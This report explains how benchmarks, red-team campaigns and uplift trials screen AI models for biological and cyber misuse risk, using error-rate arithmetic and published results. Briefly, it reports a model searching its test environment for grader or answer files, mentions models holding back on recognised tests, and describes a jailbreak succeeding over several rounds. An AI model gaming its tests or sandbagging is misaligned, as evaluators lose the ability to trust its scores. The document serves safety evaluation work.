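# Combining Benchmarks and Red-Team Tests to Screen AI Models for Misuse Risk

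## The screening decision and the errors it can make

Misuse screening tests an AI model before release to see whether it could seriously help someone do harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. A benchmark evaluation is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model. A red-team campaign is one complete attempt by skilled testers, who adapt as they go, to get harmful help from a model. Both kinds of test miss some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones. Their results sometimes disagree, so a developer who runs both needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Whether such a rule works better than relying on the better test alone depends on how often each test errs, in which direction, and whether both err on the same models.

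Screening a model is one decision that covers everyone who will use it. Developers also screen prompts once a model is in use. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its methods, describe classifiers that look for people trying to extract something dangerous. This monitoring also trades misses against false alarms, but it consists of very many small decisions, and a wrong one lets through a single exchange or annoys a single user. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, the screening decision is also final. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that after release the developer can no longer update filters, withdraw access or see what people do with their copies.

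After screening a model, the developer either flags it, treating it as hazardous, or clears it, treating it as not hazardous. The developer may still release a flagged model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity may be released once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, and development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate ones. OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026. It believed the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it strengthened the safeguards for the release. A developer may also delay a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that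 November, OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not have time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI was already rewriting its 2025 framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the framework's general shape is common in the industry. Zhang, who surveyed the policies of twelve developers, describes such policies as if-then commitments: if a model's tested capabilities cross a threshold, the developer applies safeguards chosen in advance. Shah and colleagues note that these safeguards can restrict beneficial uses and slow development, which is why developers test models first instead of applying the safeguards to all of them.

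### What makes a model hazardous

A model is hazardous if it would give a malicious user serious help towards a named harm, at or above a stated threshold. Evaluators can judge whether a test result was right only if the harm, the user and the threshold are all specified.

OpenAI's two levels for biology show how a model's rating can depend on whom it helps. A model is at High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. One way for a model to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The same model could easily be hazardous by the first standard and harmless by the second, since an expert may have known for years what a novice learns from the model. The comparison with existing tools also matters, because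 a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds little to anyone's ability to do harm, even if its answers look alarming.

Developers differ widely in how closely they specify the attacker. In Zhang's survey, current to April 2026, Magic's assumed cyberattacker was a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Amazon's policy on weapons referred to "a non-subject matter expert", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Test designers need such a description to answer Zhang's question of whether five attempts at a task or a hundred better reflect the attacker's resources.

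Thresholds can also be loosely defined. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a bioweapon, and observe that someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons are in scope. Two evaluators who decide differently can get the same score from the same test on the same model and still disagree about whether flagging it was a mistake, so error rates depend on how the threshold is defined.

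Hazard here means a model's potential to cause harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, separates this potential from realised harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters are applied to the output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Screening aims to assess competence, but tests measure performance, and they do so on stand-in tasks because evaluators will not carry out a real biological attack to test a model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends describing the attack first, then testing the few measurable capabilities that would make a critical difference to the attacker.

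### Benchmarks, red teams and uplift trials

Benchmarks are the easiest of these tests to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them in its brief on biological evaluations as easily repeatable, typically automated and comparable across models. Some benchmarks are sets of questions. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice items on skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and the VCT, a virology test, has 322 questions from doctoral-level virologists on practical laboratory know-how. Others set the model a task of many steps, such as a computer break-in, and record how far it gets. Because the questions and tasks stay the same, a developer can compare a new model's scores with those of last year's model.

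Red-team campaigns are less uniform than benchmarks because the testers, often specialists in the relevant field, adapt as they go. They simulate a misuse attempt, see what the model does and try something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this adaptability as the method's main advantage over benchmarks, since testers can design inputs to bring out the worst behaviour of one specific system. But the results also depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model has, so two campaigns against the same model are less comparable than two runs of the same benchmark.

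An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not, on a task that stands in for the harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says such a trial asks whether a model is useful rather than whether it is capable. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. An earlier RAND Corporation trial, which CSET cites, instead found that planning success depended more on participants' own expertise than on access to a language model. Because it includes a comparison group, an uplift trial comes closer than the other two tests to measuring whether a model meets the definition of hazardous, but it takes more time and people. OpenAI lists wet-lab studies among the "deep dives" it uses to check its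 automated tests, not among the tests it runs on every model.

### Capability and safeguards

For Shah and colleagues, dangerous capability evaluations establish whether a model needs protections, and red teaming establishes whether those protections are good enough. A capability evaluation tests what the model could do with refusals set aside, so OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, together with the best supporting software available. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections hold, so the testers attack the model with the protections in place.

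*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a safeguard evaluation might run. The red team has at least the access and information a novice attacker would have, including any jailbreak (a trick for getting past refusals) posted online. Its members work through a set of harmful requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest. They choose which parts of the model's output to submit, and a grader scores each submission from 0 to 1 by how much of the unprotected model's helpfulness it recovers. They see each score and may try again.

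A positive result on a capability evaluation means that the model can do the dangerous task and needs protections, while a positive result on a safeguard evaluation means that the existing protections fail and need repair. A dangerous model with strong protections should therefore test positive on capability and negative on safeguards. Both results would be correct, and they would not conflict.

Capability tests and safeguard tests differ in purpose, and they do not correspond neatly to benchmarks and red-teaming. Red teams can also test capability, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving them versions of the model that need no jailbreak. Benchmarks can test safeguards, for instance by counting how many harmful requests a model refuses. Readers need to know which version of the model produced a result, and *AI Companies Should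 Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after safety mitigations are applied. Without the pre-mitigation results, a low rate of harmful answers could mean either that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or that it has the knowledge but has learned to refuse.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer or regulator screens 100 models, 10 of them hazardous. Both tests evaluate capability with refusals set aside, so they address the same question. The benchmark has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, while the red-team campaign has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. These figures are illustrative. Nobody appears to have published measured values of both sensitivity and specificity for an AI misuse test.

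Sensitivity is the share of hazardous models that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-hazardous models that it clears. The benchmark therefore catches 9 of the 10 hazardous models and wrongly flags 36 of the 90 non-hazardous ones, or 40 per cent. The red team catches 7 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 90, or 4.5 on average.

| Illustrative results for 100 models | Benchmark | Red-team campaign |
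|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models flagged (of 10) | 9 | 7 |
| Hazardous models cleared | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless models flagged (of 90) | 36 | 4.5 |
| Harmless models cleared | 54 | 85.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 61% |

In the last row, four out of five flags are wrong, even though the benchmark catches nine in ten hazardous models. Harmless models outnumber hazardous ones nine to one, so even a moderate error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI says that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity, so the illustrative benchmark has high recall but very low precision.

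Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of this screen. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most cases are harmless, software that monitors AI agents can achieve high accuracy through correct negatives while missing much of the real risk. The same applies to screening models. The benchmark classifies 63 of 100 models correctly, whereas a developer who cleared all 100 without testing them would classify 90 correctly but miss every risky one.

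Precision also changes with the population, even when the test stays the same. If 50 of the 100 models were hazardous, the benchmark would flag 45 of them and 20 of the rest, and 69 per cent of its flags would be correct. It helps to separate what the test contributes from what was already likely. The prior odds are the odds that a model is hazardous before the result in question comes in, here 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is from a hazardous model than from a non-hazardous one. For a flag it equals

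sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity),

which is 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25 for the benchmark and 0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14 for the red team. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. After a benchmark flag they are 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, which is the 20 per cent in the table. After a red-team flag they are 14 to 9, which is the 61 per cent. The red team finds fewer hazardous models, yet its flag is far stronger evidence, and nearly all of that strength comes from how seldom it accuses a harmless one.

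### Moving the pass mark

A benchmark produces a score, and someone chooses the score at which the test flags a model. OpenAI sets such cutoffs in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds". A separate threshold, in the definition of a hazardous model, determines which models are hazardous, so changing a cutoff changes only which models the test flags.

Raising the mark at which a benchmark flags a model lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. If the illustrative benchmark flags any model that answers at least 60 per cent of its questions correctly, lowering the mark to 50 per cent might catch all 10 hazardous models but flag 60 harmless ones. Raising it to 70 per cent might catch 7 hazardous models and flag 18 harmless ones. (These extra figures are invented, like the original pair.) A mark of zero flags every model, and an unreachable mark flags none. A benchmark therefore has a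 curve of possible sensitivities and specificities, on which 0.90 and 0.60 is one point, and a comparison with another test should take account of the curve. At the 70 per cent mark, this benchmark catches as many hazardous models as the red team but flags four times as many harmless ones, so the red team is the better test at that level of sensitivity.

Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm, and developers sometimes accept false positives on purpose. Shah and colleagues describe safety buffers, in which the developer sets the threshold low enough to flag a model before it reaches the dangerous level, leaving time to prepare safeguards. These early flags are false positives when measured against the dangerous level itself.

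Red-team campaigns also have a pass mark, though a less visible one. It depends on how much help testers must extract before they call an attempt a success, and on what they compare that help with. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises commonly end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with a web search. A team working to that standard would flag many models that give no more help than a search engine, and its specificity could fall well below 0.95. A benchmark of very hard tasks with a high pass mark, on the other hand, might flag few models and be right about most of them. The sensitive benchmark and the specific red team are assumptions of the example, and the roles could be reversed for another pair of tests.

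## How benchmark evaluations err

Errors at any step in building or using a benchmark can cause it to miss a hazardous model or flag a harmless one. A developer starts from a threat scenario, such as a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus. Test writers turn part of what the novice would need into questions. The model answers them, a grader scores the answers, and the developer compares the score with a threshold.

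### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well AI models help with the parts of laboratory work that textbooks leave out. When an experiment fails, a virologist often has to interpret an ambiguous image and decide what to try next, a skill usually learned from colleagues. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each had done at least a year of graduate research, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

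In the format SecureBio recommends, each question comes with several statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. Random guessing on a question with four statements would succeed about one time in sixteen, so luck affects scores less than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the areas they had named as their expertise. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, notes that the virologists could use the internet. They averaged 22.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median expert in February 2024, and OpenAI's o3 later outscored 94 per cent of the experts on the questions they had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored all of them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing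 Report* gives a slightly higher score for that model's successor. The open-weight developer Reflection AI, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also ran 13 open-weight models on the text-only part of a July 2026 version of the test, which has 279 questions.

| Who answered | Which questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | Original test, matched to expertise | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Original test | 33.6% |
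| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original test | 37.6% |
| o3 | Original test | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Original test | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original test | about 54% |
| Expert virologists | 2026 version, text only | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2, best of 13 open-weight models | 2026 version, text only | 56.4% |

These scores do not mean that the models are better virologists than the experts. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse at matching that consensus than it had expected. Models may match it so well because they train on text by many specialists. SecureBio also says the test does not measure hazard as such, because laboratories use all the techniques in it every day for beneficial research.

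### How a benchmark misses a hazardous model

Benchmarks can miss dangerous knowledge because their writers leave some material out. SecureBio excluded a small part of virology from the VCT because it judged the material too hazardous. In principle, a model could be weak on ordinary virology but know a dangerous procedure well, though this seems unlikely in a model trained on general text. SecureBio narrowed this gap in coverage with the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse.

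Steps that no question covers are a bigger problem. An attacker who knows how to culture a virus must still get hold of its genetic material, and companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. The VCT covers laboratory work, so it does not show whether a model could help someone evade that screening. SecureBio tests this with two separate tasks in which the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. Models that do well on the VCT do not always do well on these tasks. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI's own model, Beam, tied for third of 13 models on the VCT but came eleventh on both DNA tasks. Kimi K3, which scored slightly below Beam on the VCT, was the best of the 13 at evading the screening. Each task used only ten DNA sequences, so these rankings are rough, but a developer relying on the VCT alone would have put the two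 models in the wrong order for this step.

Other misses come from the way testers run the model, and refusals are the most obvious cause. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the pathogen test when SecureBio ran it. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would have made the model seem to lack the knowledge, but it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, though those few questions may have been easier than the rest. The effect was stronger with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecureBio, the version with safeguards refused the screening task outright, while a version without refusals did better on it than any model SecureBio had tested before.

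Removing refusals can also lower a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, mentions an OpenAI model whose released version scored higher on two such tests than the version without safety training. The standard recommends testing both versions.

Small technical faults also affect scores. Reflection AI's report describes models that copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which caused the grading software to treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI had to strip out the sign before scoring. The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. Beam averaged 27.9 per cent on the screening task, but 51.6 per cent when counting only the best of three attempts at each sequence. An attacker who could tell a good attempt from a bad one would get help closer to the second figure.

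Finally, a developer can set the threshold too high. None of the VCT scores in the table reaches 60 per cent, so a threshold of 80 per cent would have flagged none of these models. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the shortfall. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave different answers from the experts, and McCaslin and colleagues cite older biology benchmarks on which scores levelled off well below 100 per cent, probably because of faulty questions. If the key contains enough errors, even a model that answers every question correctly cannot reach a very high threshold.

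### Leaked answers and saturated scores

If test questions get into a model's training data, the model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Its score then overstates how much it could help with a new problem. SecureBio's web-search filter removed questions whose answers were already easy to find, but it cannot stop someone from posting the questions later. Agents may also look for answers during the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Beam searched its test environment for files with names suggesting graders or expected answers. Beam found nothing that helped, but in a carelessly built environment the same search could have produced a high score and caused the model to be wrongly flagged as a misuse risk.

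Saturation is a more general problem. A benchmark is saturated, for screening purposes, when nearly every new model passes the threshold and the score no longer separates them. On the pathogen test, all 13 models that Reflection AI compared scored between 48 and 61 per cent, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. A developer who set the threshold at 31 per cent, SecureBio's reference point for experts, would flag all 13, hazardous or not. Sensitivity would be 1 and specificity 0, so a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not change the odds that a model is hazardous.

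A higher threshold might separate the models again, since none of them is near 100 per cent. But the developer would need to know which score corresponds to serious help for an attacker, and the differences between the leading models are too small to be very informative. Harder tests can help, though not always for long. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median human expert on all three agent tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 designed the DNA fragments correctly in every run. Tests of safeguards can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them.

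### Epoch AI's review of the biological tests

Even an honest, unsaturated score may reflect knowledge that would not help anyone do harm. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined what eight developers had published about their biological tests. Anthropic had just applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. Ho and Berg wanted to know whether the tests supported that decision.

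Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The most common were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and parts of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg considered the VCT by far the most informative, because it covers practical knowledge that someone growing a virus would need. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asks the model to find errors that the test writers inserted into a published protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

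Ho and Berg could say less about the other tests because developers described them in so little detail. In Anthropic's trial of bioweapons planning, people with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125 per cent. Anthropic did not explain whether scores could go above 100 per cent. Ho and Berg accept that developers must keep some details secret, but doubt that secrecy explains omissions like this one. They also note that developers have an incentive to test too little, since finding a danger brings extra work and restrictions. As of June 2025, they had found no published biological results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

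Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons had raised two objections that the tests barely addressed: much laboratory skill comes only from practice, and making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought that both objections had some merit and that answering them would probably take experiments in real laboratories. But they did not consider the objections decisive, because some practical knowledge can be put into words, and the VCT tests that kind, and because quite a few people already have access to a laboratory.

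Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But the tests did make the danger plausible, and they judged Anthropic largely justified in adding protections. That judgment depends partly on which error one considers worse. Someone more concerned about needless restrictions could accept all of their evidence and still have waited to add protections.

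A small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* suggests that a model's knowledge can far exceed the help it gives beginners. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, both of which score more than twice the expert average on the text-only VCT questions. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but the trial does not fully support this, because it had no group working without a model and one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, compared with an average of 6.6 for the Kimi K3 group. The trial does show that most of these novices could not produce a workable plan in five hours, even with a model that scores highly on the test.

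### Gaps in a cyber benchmark

Cyber benchmarks have similar gaps. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, then compared them with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. None of the questions covered breaking into a network, moving from one machine to another, or preparing the resources for an attack. The stage with the most questions, evading defences, had 23, but ATT&CK lists 457 techniques for it. Exceptional skill at breaking into networks would not have raised a model's score on this test.

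Lukošiūtė and Swanda mainly object that researchers treat success on a task as direct evidence of risk. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck for attackers. Part of this argument concerns whether criminals adopt a tool, which affects realised harm more than a model's potential for harm. But the point about bottlenecks matters for screening, because a model that speeds up an already easy step gives an attacker little serious help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that benchmarks can also understate risk, since they give the model one particular set of tools and a determined attacker might build a better one.

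The leading models have improved greatly since that critique. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit a software flaw to run code of its choosing. Because exposure to past software flaws might have affected the results, OpenAI added two new benchmarks, one of them an internal edition of ExploitBench labelled June to August 2026. It also used evaluations by its own and outside experts, and judged that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level. In OpenAI's judgement, then, the perfect score was not a false alarm, but no later model can score higher, so the original ExploitBench can no longer show whether a later model is more dangerous.

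### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Ho and Berg express a common view of benchmarks when they say that a poor score is reassuring and a good one highly ambiguous. The illustrative figures fit this view. For a model that a test clears, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity,

which is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or one-sixth, for the benchmark, and 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or nearly one-third, for the red team. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, clearance by the benchmark lowers the odds to 1 to 54, so just under 2 per cent of the models it clears are hazardous. Among models the red team clears, the figure is 3.4 per cent. A flag from the benchmark, by contrast, only doubles the chance that a model is hazardous, from 10 to 20 per cent.

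The benchmark is better at ruling danger out because its sensitivity is high, and poor testing can eliminate that advantage. Suppose that refusals and weak prompting cut its sensitivity to 0.50. If specificity is unchanged, the likelihood ratio for a low score rises to 0.83, so a low score gives almost no evidence that the model isn't dangerous. Even if poor testing also removed every false flag, the ratio would fall only to 0.50, three times its original value.

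Question difficulty also matters, because easy benchmarks are better for ruling out danger and hard ones are better for confirming it. McCaslin and colleagues observe that a model is clearly weak in an area if it does badly on a very easy test of it. A low score on the VCT, which is very hard, is less reassuring, because a model that scores 20 per cent is close to the average expert and could still teach a novice a good deal. This is even more true of SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, on which biologists with doctorates average less than 14 per cent.

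For a low score to rule danger out, several things must therefore be true:

- The harm must depend on the skill that the questions test, so that a model without it could not give serious help in some other way.
- The questions must be no harder than the help an attacker would need.
- Testers must get as much out of the model as an attacker could, with refusals removed and with comparable tools and numbers of attempts. For an open-weight model this includes whatever further training an attacker might add.
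- The grader must recognise correct answers, and there must be enough questions that the low score is unlikely to be chance.
- The model must not have held back because it recognised the test.

Developers of the most capable models can now rarely use low scores to rule out danger, because their models seldom score low on the biology tests in use. High scores do not easily show that a model is dangerous either, because the remaining steps in biology are physical and a question cannot test them. A cyber task can come much closer to the real act, since breaking into a copy of a program takes much the same work as breaking into the program itself. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio has been moving from testing whether a model knows biology towards testing whether it expands what people could do to cause harm.

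### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Readers cannot tell from a published score alone whether it meets the conditions for ruling out danger. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM so that readers could check. Its 28 criteria cover chemical and biological benchmarks and draw on comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

Under STREAM, a developer describes the attacker it has in mind. It also states which score ranges, if any, would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and whether it chose those ranges before running the test. In an invented example, a developer records in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A science undergraduate scores 60 per cent, and multiple-choice questions are easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model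 that scores lower almost certainly lacks the skill. A score of 60 per cent or more is only minor evidence of danger and leads to further tests.

Other criteria cover the test itself. The developer should give a sample question, the number of questions, the scoring method and the checks made on the answer key. It should identify the model version tested and the active safeguards, and describe the prompts, tools and computing limits. It should report the number of runs, a margin of uncertainty for the score and, if refusals affected the result, the number of refusals. For a human baseline, it should explain who took part, how it recruited them and whether they answered the same questions as the model. It should also say what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong and mention any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results.

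Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM lets the developer leave them out of the public report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer can satisfy every criterion and still run a poor test. It does make gaps in a report easier to spot. For the VCT, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the number of questions, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the experts' score, but it does not separate refusals from wrong answers. Beam failed 48 per cent of the questions, and a reader cannot tell how many of those it refused but could have answered.

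## How red-team evaluations err

Each red-team campaign requires many decisions that a benchmark settles once for every model. The developer picks the testers, gives them a version of the model and sets a deadline. The testers choose which misuse scenarios to try and how to follow up each answer. Graders then judge what the testers obtained, and someone turns those judgements into a verdict on the model. A poor decision early in the campaign usually leads to a miss, because the testers never see the dangerous capability. Poor grading can cause either a miss or a false alarm.

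### Choosing the testers

Developers often choose outside testers by reputation. Amazon (2025) reports that it selected specialist teams to test its Nova models based on the teams' industry standing, earlier work with other developers and contributions to safety standards. These criteria are sensible, but they do not measure how often a team finds a capability that a model has. A developer could check this by having the team test a positive control, a model known to have the capability.

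Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of two expert teams testing the same model for misuse risk, so it is unknown how much results differ between teams, but the differences could be large. Zhang cites RAND researchers who warn that even small differences in expertise or resources can have large effects on AI biology tests. In Reflection AI's planning trial, one Kimi K3 user scored 56, while nine others with the same model, task and time averaged about 1, though all ten were beginners rather than professional testers.

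Narrow expertise causes more predictable misses. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift trial in which Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release model and others had only ordinary internet access. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. By the trial's criteria, the model gave material help only with radiological plans, so a campaign staffed by biologists would have missed that help.

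The panel included scientists and specialists in terrorism and security, and the two groups sometimes reached different results. For chemical plans, the scientists' scores showed no improvement in the science. But when participants used the model to revise an existing plan, the security specialists' scores showed practical gains close to the threshold for material help. A panel made up only of chemists would have missed these gains.

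### Refusals and silent filters

Refusals can hide a capability from a red team just as they can from a benchmark, and testers with access only to the released product may not realise that something blocked an answer. In *FUSE*, where an automated agent acted as the red team, three Claude models returned empty replies in 68 to 79 per cent of turns with no error message, which suggests that a filter outside the model had removed the answers.

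Those empty replies changed the results considerably. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resisting the agent across all scenarios, but 69.4 in the 76 scenarios where every reply came through. *FUSE* also gives each model an expected-harm score, which combines how often it answers with how usable its answers are. When empty replies were counted as refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.9 and looked safer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model that scored 69.6. When only written refusals were counted, its score rose to 77.2, the highest expected harm of the twelve models.

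An empty reply counts as a success in a safeguard evaluation, as long as the filter stays in place. In a capability evaluation it is missing data, and a team that takes it as evidence that the model lacks the capability will tend to clear hazardous models.

### Limited time and untested scenarios

A red-team campaign may miss a failure if it stops too soon. In one *FUSE* test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a hazardous request in the first round but supplied a complete protocol by the fifth.

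Chance also plays a part, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, testers have an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 98 per cent chance in 392. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Skilled testers learn from their failures and may do better, but a team with the wrong idea about where the danger lies could work for many more hours without getting any closer to a success.

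Testers also have to decide which scenarios to leave out. Gupta and colleagues fixed the target, the harmful agent and the budget in advance so graders could compare plans. In three of the four domains, the imagined attacker worked alone with $7,500. If testers find that a model gives that attacker no material help, it could still help a better-funded group or someone using a different agent.

Results also depend on how participants use the model. Some had the model from the start, while others used it to improve a plan they had already written. In at least one domain, these two uses produced statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so testing only one would have given a misleading picture of the model.

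### Output that sounds more dangerous than it is

An answer can read like expert help and still fail in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, cites earlier research in which many apparent jailbreak successes contained invented or useless instructions. It also cites evidence that some models give deliberately false answers that only sound harmful. A grader without specialist knowledge will find these answers hard to tell from real help, and in biology nobody can safely test the instructions to find out.

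Some grading rules don't take correctness into account. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model complied, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. That is reasonable in a study of safeguards, which tests whether the model refuses. In a capability evaluation, the same rule would flag models that comply but can't produce anything that works.

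Red-team evaluations sometimes include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests listed under political activities. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

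Correct answers can also cause false flags if the attacker could have found them online. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated many of the model-assisted plans as expert-level:

| Domain | Model-assisted plans | Rated expert-level or better | Material help beyond internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
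| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

A red team that saw only the model-assisted plans could have flagged the model in all four domains, although the comparison group supports a flag in only one. The chemical and radiological plans received almost the same share of expert-level ratings, so the red team could not have told from the ratings alone where the model had helped.

However, the other three flags would not necessarily have been false. To count as material, an improvement had to be large enough, pass a strict statistical correction for multiple comparisons, and appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that such corrections can hide real risks, and that overlooking a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The experts also had to predict whether the plans would work, because nobody carried them out.

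Lenient grading would erode the illustrative red team's main strength, its high specificity. If graders counted any expert-sounding answer as serious help and specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the red team would wrongly flag 18 of the 90 harmless models instead of 4.5. If it still caught 7 hazardous models, only 28 per cent of its flags would be correct, down from 61 per cent.

### How closely expert graders agree

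Specialists can agree well when they grade the same material. For *FUSE*, three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 conversations for how well the model resisted misuse and 50 answers for how usable the harmful content was. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders give identical scores, was 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers. The experts did not know which model they were grading or what score the automated grader had given.

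| Average score out of 100 | Holding out (50 conversations) | Harmful content (50 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the experts | 62.9 and 62.1 | 46.1 and 43.7 |
| The strictest expert | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Automated grader | 82.5 | 60.4 |

Although the experts largely agreed about which answers were worse, one gave consistently lower scores. If a developer flagged any model whose answers averaged 40 or more for harmful content, two of the experts would have flagged a model that gave these answers and the third would have cleared it.

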